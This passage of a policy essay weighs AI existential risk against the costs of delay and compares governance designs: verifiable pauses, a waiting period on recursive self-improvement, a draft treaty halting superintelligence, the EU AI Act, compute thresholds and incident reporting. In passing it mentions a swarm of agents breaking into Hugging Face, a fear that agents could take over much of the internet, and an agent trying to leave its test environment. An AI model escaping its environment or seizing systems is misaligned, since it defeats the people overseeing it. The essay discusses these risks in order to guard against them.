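With a *γ* of 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because wealth can improve a life only so much. Longer lives justify far more risk, since they directly offset the risk of death. Jones notes that in the model, a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse because it also prevents all future generations, and they should accept less risk than the table allows.

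The model compares adopting AI with doing without it, and leaves out the option of making it safer first. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, added pauses that reduce the risk. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code and said that, once corrected, the model made a pause the best choice in some cases. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing the risk would be justified in most of the cases he considered, even if future generations were given no weight.

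### What delay costs

Lost income is a fairly weak argument against a short delay. Suppose AI would raise American growth by one percentage point for twenty years, and the government postpones it by a year. Output would be about 1% lower throughout those years, or roughly $900 a year per person. At a discount rate of 4%, the present value of that loss is about $12,000 per person. Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000, so the delay would be worth the lost income if it cut each person's risk of dying in an AI disaster by at least 0.12 percentage points.

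Lost medical progress is a stronger argument. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. He supposes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, for an average of 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build it, people alive today would live longer on average if it were built, as long as the risk of extinction was below 97%.

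But people could also wait, and safety research might reduce the risk in the meantime. If it cuts the risk by a tenth each year, Bostrom finds that people should wait about eight months when the risk starts at 20%, and more than nine years when it starts at 50%. In both cases they launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that level, another year would improve the chance of success by about 2.4%, roughly the share of people who would die while waiting.

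He also recommends moving quickly until AGI exists, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. Researchers would learn fastest during that pause because they could study the actual system. The length of the pause should depend on what their tests found. If a rival were also close to AGI, such a pause could be hard to keep, for the same reason that *q* mattered in the two-period example.

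A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that the conclusion depends heavily on unusual assumptions that the paper should have made more prominent. The most important is that only people alive today count, although Bostrom says so in his subtitle and leaves future generations for later work. The result changes if the aim is instead humanity's long-term survival and other causes of extinction add a risk of 0.1% a year. With the same rate of safety progress and a starting risk from AI of 20%, the optimal delay rises from eight months to about 29 years, and the risk at launch falls to just under 1%.

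The medical benefits are also less certain, and less dependent on superintelligence, than the 1,400-year figure implies. New treatments would still need trials, and specialised AI might find many of them without the most dangerous systems. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing from a source other than superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. Delaying only the most advanced general systems would therefore lead to fewer deaths than a delay that also stopped medical AI.

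How much people lose by waiting also varies. In Bostrom's model, someone with a 6% chance of dying each year, about what an 80-year-old faces, should be willing to launch at a risk of about 36%, while the average person would wait until the risk fell to 19%. People who are ill or poor also have more to gain from an early launch, and children have more to lose if it is rushed. Everyone would share one launch date, so these interests conflict, which an average over the whole population doesn't show.

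## How each view would design governance

A government that decides to act has to work out what triggers a rule, what the rule covers, who checks compliance, what the consequences of a mistake would be, and how the rule ends. People who hold the three views would answer these questions differently.

| | Transition view | Correctable-accumulation view | Accumulation-to-collapse view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
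| **Trigger** | A level of capability, before any harm | A risky use or a reported harm | Signs that people or institutions are losing influence |
| **What it covers** | Training and research at a few developers | Products, sector by sector | Combined effects across sectors |
| **Who checks** | Inspectors inside companies, and rival governments | Courts and existing regulators | A network of monitors that share data |
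| **Cost of a mistake** | Permanent if the rule comes too late | Usually repairable | Hidden at first, then permanent |
| **How it ends** | When developers can show that the next step is safe | Regulators revise it as evidence comes in | No natural end |

### A pause that developers can verify

In June 2026, Favaro and Clark asked for the ability to pause AI development, not for an immediate stop. They argued that a meaningful pause needs several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to confirm that the others have stopped. A company that stops alone mainly changes who is in the lead. They expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so.

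They added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they did not define any of these. Disputes over such details can prevent an agreement. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union both proposed abolishing atomic bombs but could not agree on the order of the steps.

Creating the option to pause is worthwhile even for a government that doubts it will ever need to pause. If AI progress stalls, which Favaro and Clark consider possible but unlikely, the government will have wasted some money on inspection methods. If progress continues and nobody has developed those methods, rivals won't be able to trust each other to pause.

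### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps that September. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. The Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building AI persuaded him that it was time to slow down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one in the break-in could take over much of the internet. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research on today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

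His November essay outlines a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks each time they start to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed testers examine the models, and the government can block a release or a training run.
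- Outside evaluators work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
- Companies may not train or deploy models past certain levels of capability unless safety and security have kept pace.

The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During that time a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a trial of the same idea.

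A fixed wait has more effect as progress gets faster. Suppose each generation of models helps to build the next. If a generation takes four months to develop, a 75-day wait makes that time about 60% longer. If AI has cut development to one month, the same wait makes it three and a half times as long. The wait would limit progress to about five successive generations a year, however good AI systems became at research.

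The word "significantly" could undermine this rule. A company that improved its model in many small steps might never trigger a wait, so the agency would have to compare each version with the last one that had completed a waiting period. Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. He estimates that it would then delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

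Evaluators also need the right to share what they find. METR had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its report. A law could let evaluators give such evidence to a regulator in confidence, so that commercial secrecy would not prevent an official check.

### A draft treaty to stop

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI.

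The coalition would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, or individual calculations, and monitor those that use more than 10²². People could keep using the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but nobody could train another model with that many. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years.

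The coalition would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could train it unmonitored. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the relevant research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

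Penalties for a government that broke the agreement, or for an outsider that tried to build superintelligence, would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to sabotage. Sabotage carries the dangers of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, although an agreed rule would at least make clear what provokes an attack.

The restrictions would end when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest signs such as a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Researchers could not test the methods directly on superintelligence without building it, so the decision would rest on the judgement of the council that runs the agreement. The council's first members would be the United States and China.

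Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this does not exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. They also admit that the plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, but they accept these losses because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable.

### Objections to slowing down

Favaro and Clark concede that the inspections and trust behind the 1987 missile treaty took decades to develop. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, points out that their essay never mentions China, which he thinks is unlikely to join an AI treaty. He suspects that Beijing is interested in safeguards largely as a way to reduce the American advantage. The September agreement between Trump and Xi to share information about AI dangers is a small sign of cooperation, but it requires far less of either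 country than stopping would.

A partial pause could also help whoever ignores it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Amodei would keep strict export controls on chips while negotiating. This would preserve the American lead but may convince Chinese leaders that the real purpose is to hold them back. Soviet leaders rejected the Baruch Plan for a similar reason.

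Some critics distrust the people making the proposals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had filed to go public only days before its June essay. Dawn adds that in February Anthropic had dropped a promise to hold back dangerous AI even if rivals were close to matching it. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the intelligence explosion as one of the promises that feed the AI boom. These are good reasons to want outside checks on what AI companies report, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary, and several people with no shares to sell have given the same warning.

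Slowing down might also concentrate power. The researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), complains that Anthropic uses its best model for its own frontier research but does not let others do the same. He argues that if the leading company really wants to slow self-improvement, it should stop using its top model for that research and let everyone else use it. His plan would reduce the leader's advantage but would not stop the frontier from advancing, because a rival could use the model to build a better one.

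The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei asks for too little. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests ways to enforce a temporary pause, such as making companies use all their computing power to run models for customers. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that a takeoff would need six more generations of Claude, in which case a 14-day wait for each would add 84 days in total.

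A government can't satisfy both Lifland and the people who fear losing to China, but it loses little by starting with evaluators and inspection methods. Both are useful for a short wait and necessary for a long stop.

### Repairing harms as they appear

On the correctable-accumulation view, regulators who try to predict dangerous abilities will often be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society better at withstanding harm from any source. They favour legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, incident reporting, help for defenders who want to use AI, openly available models, and several regulators instead of one.

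Resilience often depends on routine maintenance. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through British hospitals, which had to cancel roughly 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed it. Prompt updates and offline copies of patient records would protect a hospital whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign army or a runaway AI agent. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps with engineered diseases, may be too hard to defend against, and that defenders may need more time than attackers allow.

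Liability does not depend on a forecast, because courts act after the harm. It works well for a biased hiring tool but badly for a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is $0.5 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have obeyed every regulation, and that liability is not enough by itself, and both points seem right.

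Incident reports help companies learn from each other's mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake six weeks earlier, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the American government set up a system that let crews report errors confidentially and with some protection from punishment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

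Sector-specific rules rely on regulators who already know the field. A medical regulator can check whether a diagnostic tool helps patients and withdraw it if it doesn't. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, borrows from aviation regulation but applies the approach to the most powerful AI models themselves. Testers would look for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and the government could block or reverse a release. He would hold off on tougher rules, like those for nuclear materials, until systems become more dangerous.

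American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the 737 MAX's safety certification, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Governments around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash. A regulator could withdraw an AI product almost as quickly, unless its maker had released the weights.

### Watching for lost influence

Kasirzadeh proposes two tiers. A central body would oversee the development of advanced AI, with international monitoring and emergency plans, because a decisive catastrophe could come quickly. A network of bodies would watch particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks that spread between banks. Sharing data matters because harms in different sectors can combine. For example, a media regulator might see more fake videos and an election office might see falling trust, but neither would know that the two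 problems were making each other worse.

A monitor also needs someone with the power to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open warnings against it, about three times the number at similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but did not force the bank to fix them in time.

Researchers have not yet agreed on what the network should measure, but the indicators Kulveit and colleagues suggest, such as labour's share of output, are a start. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds three for AI companies: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and where computing power goes. Governments could also track how much they depend on people. In the United States, taxes on individuals' income and on payrolls supply more than four fifths of federal revenue.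 If that share fell steadily as AI spread, the government would depend less on workers, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Another possible measure is how often officials overrule an AI system. A low rate is ambiguous, because the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped paying attention. An agency could tell the difference by planting errors. Airport security services already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. If benefits officers caught only three of ten planted mistakes, their approval would be a formality. Hospitals and ministries could also practise working for a day without AI and record which services failed.

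None of these indicators has a known danger level, so a government would have to choose a threshold and commit in advance to a response. The first response should be inexpensive, such as a public inquiry or a retraining programme, because false alarms will be common. A stronger measure, such as reserving certain decisions for people, could follow if the decline continued. The government should commit early because officials who have come to rely on the systems may later find reasons to dismiss the warning.

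### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines rules based on how AI is used with a capability threshold. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. For "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit decisions and policing, developers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, whatever the size of the model.

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter if a model poses "systemic risk". The Center for Data Innovation explains that the law presumes such risk above 10²⁵ operations, but a developer can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce the dangers, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also classify a model below the threshold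 as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new law.

A set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk uses, so the current timetable is:

| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| **February 2025** | Bans on certain uses |
| **August 2025** | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| **August 2026** | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
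| **December 2027** | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| **August 2028** | Rules for high-risk AI inside products such as toys and lifts (originally August 2027) |

Companies therefore don't yet have to obey the part of the Act that matters most on the correctable-accumulation view. The threshold already applies, but on the transition view it leaves a large gap, because the Act mostly concerns models that companies put on the European market. A company that used a powerful model only inside its own laboratory, to build the next one, would largely escape the Act. The Act also exempts military AI. It does even less about accumulated loss of influence, because regulators examine one system or model at a time and nobody has to add up the effects.

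### Why triggers age

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois all use that number as their threshold. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks a threshold of 10²⁶ alone would miss some strong models, and that it failed to cover the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains models more efficiently.

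Training compute used to be a fairly good guide to capability. Epoch AI explains that pretraining once took 90% to 99% of that compute, so a larger total generally meant a bigger model, more data and better results. Developers now also improve models by other means, such as generating training data with AI or training a small model on a large one's outputs. A regulator that counts only the small model's own training compute misses the compute that went into the large one.

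Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for about two years of progress. A low threshold also covers more models over time, as ordinary developers reach a scale that only the leaders could reach before. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. It also considers a moving threshold that covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would add about 15 models a year. That would keep the regulator's work manageable, but it would exempt a new model as dangerous as one the regulator had examined closely two years earlier.

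OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Companies would adopt common limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss measures the result of pretraining rather than the effort, so a developer could not avoid the limit by using more efficient methods. But pretraining loss leaves out later training, and Kaplan thinks a complete system would have to make up for this.

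Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute as a first filter. It argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would be expensive and would hurt start-ups most, while a threshold limits testing to companies that can afford it. This is a good reason to use compute to decide which developers a regulator looks at first, but it doesn't show that everyone below the threshold is safe. A law could combine a compute threshold with the power to test any model that performs unusually well, and schedule a yearly revision of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol similarly allowed governments to tighten its limits.

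In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worries that Kaplan's figure is very bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. A reply points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more, and that the most dangerous abilities may still need a great deal of compute. The draft treaty's ban begins at 10²⁴, a hundredth of Kaplan's figure, so it probably still has some margin. That margin shrinks with every improvement in training methods, and a secret project would need fewer chips than negotiators had assumed.

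### Measures that suit all three views

A duty to report incidents is worth having whichever view is right. Reports could reveal a dangerous system before it spreads, help firms avoid each other's mistakes, and give Kasirzadeh's monitors data they could not collect themselves. Legal protection for whistleblowers, better security for model weights, and outside evaluators inside the leading companies are also worth having under either view. Such rules are easy to repeal if they prove unnecessary.

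People who agree that AI incidents should be reported may still disagree about what to report. Someone who fears a sudden transition wants reports of near misses in internal tests, such as an agent trying to leave its test environment, while someone who fears slow decline wants reports of thousands of small harms, such as wrongly refused benefits, that have no single date or culprit. A form that companies fill in after an accident would miss the small harms, so a reporting system needs regular statistics as well as urgent alerts.

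Backups and human skills similarly help with many kinds of problems. A power company that can run its grid without AI is better prepared for a hacked system, a faulty update or a model that its developer has to withdraw.

### Where the views conflict

A licensing body that allowed only a few developers to train powerful models would make a dangerous system easier to stop. It would also create the single point of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about, and whoever controlled the body could use it to stay in power. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse parts of their plan, but argue that without it, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

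A example with invented numbers shows why it matters when such a rule ends. Suppose AI poses a 1% risk of irreversible disaster in each of the next five years, after which safety research has solved the problem. A licensing body cuts that annual risk to 0.4%, but each year it exists there is a 0.2% chance that somebody uses it to seize lasting power. Without the body, the total risk is 4.9%. If governments create it and dissolve it after five years, the risk is 3.0%. If it survives for thirty years, the risk is 7.7%, higher than if it had never existed. An expiry date can therefore matter as much as the licensing itself, so the body should expire unless lawmakers vote to renew it.

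Kasirzadeh's two tiers reduce the conflict by limiting a central body to the most advanced development and leaving uses to many regulators, but they do not remove it. Openly available models let small firms compete and defenders study the technology, but no government can recall one that turns out to be dangerous. Secrecy about training methods keeps them from reckless developers but also keeps evidence from the public. In both cases a government has to judge which mistake would be harder to undo.

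The two accumulation views also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders such as hospitals and power companies to adopt AI quickly, before attackers gain an advantage. People who fear accumulated dependence worry that each adoption makes it harder to go back. A hospital can adopt AI and still be able to go back if it keeps enough staff who can work without the tools. But it has to pay for them every year, and a competitor that lets its staff lose those skills will be cheaper, so regulators would have to require every hospital to keep such staff.
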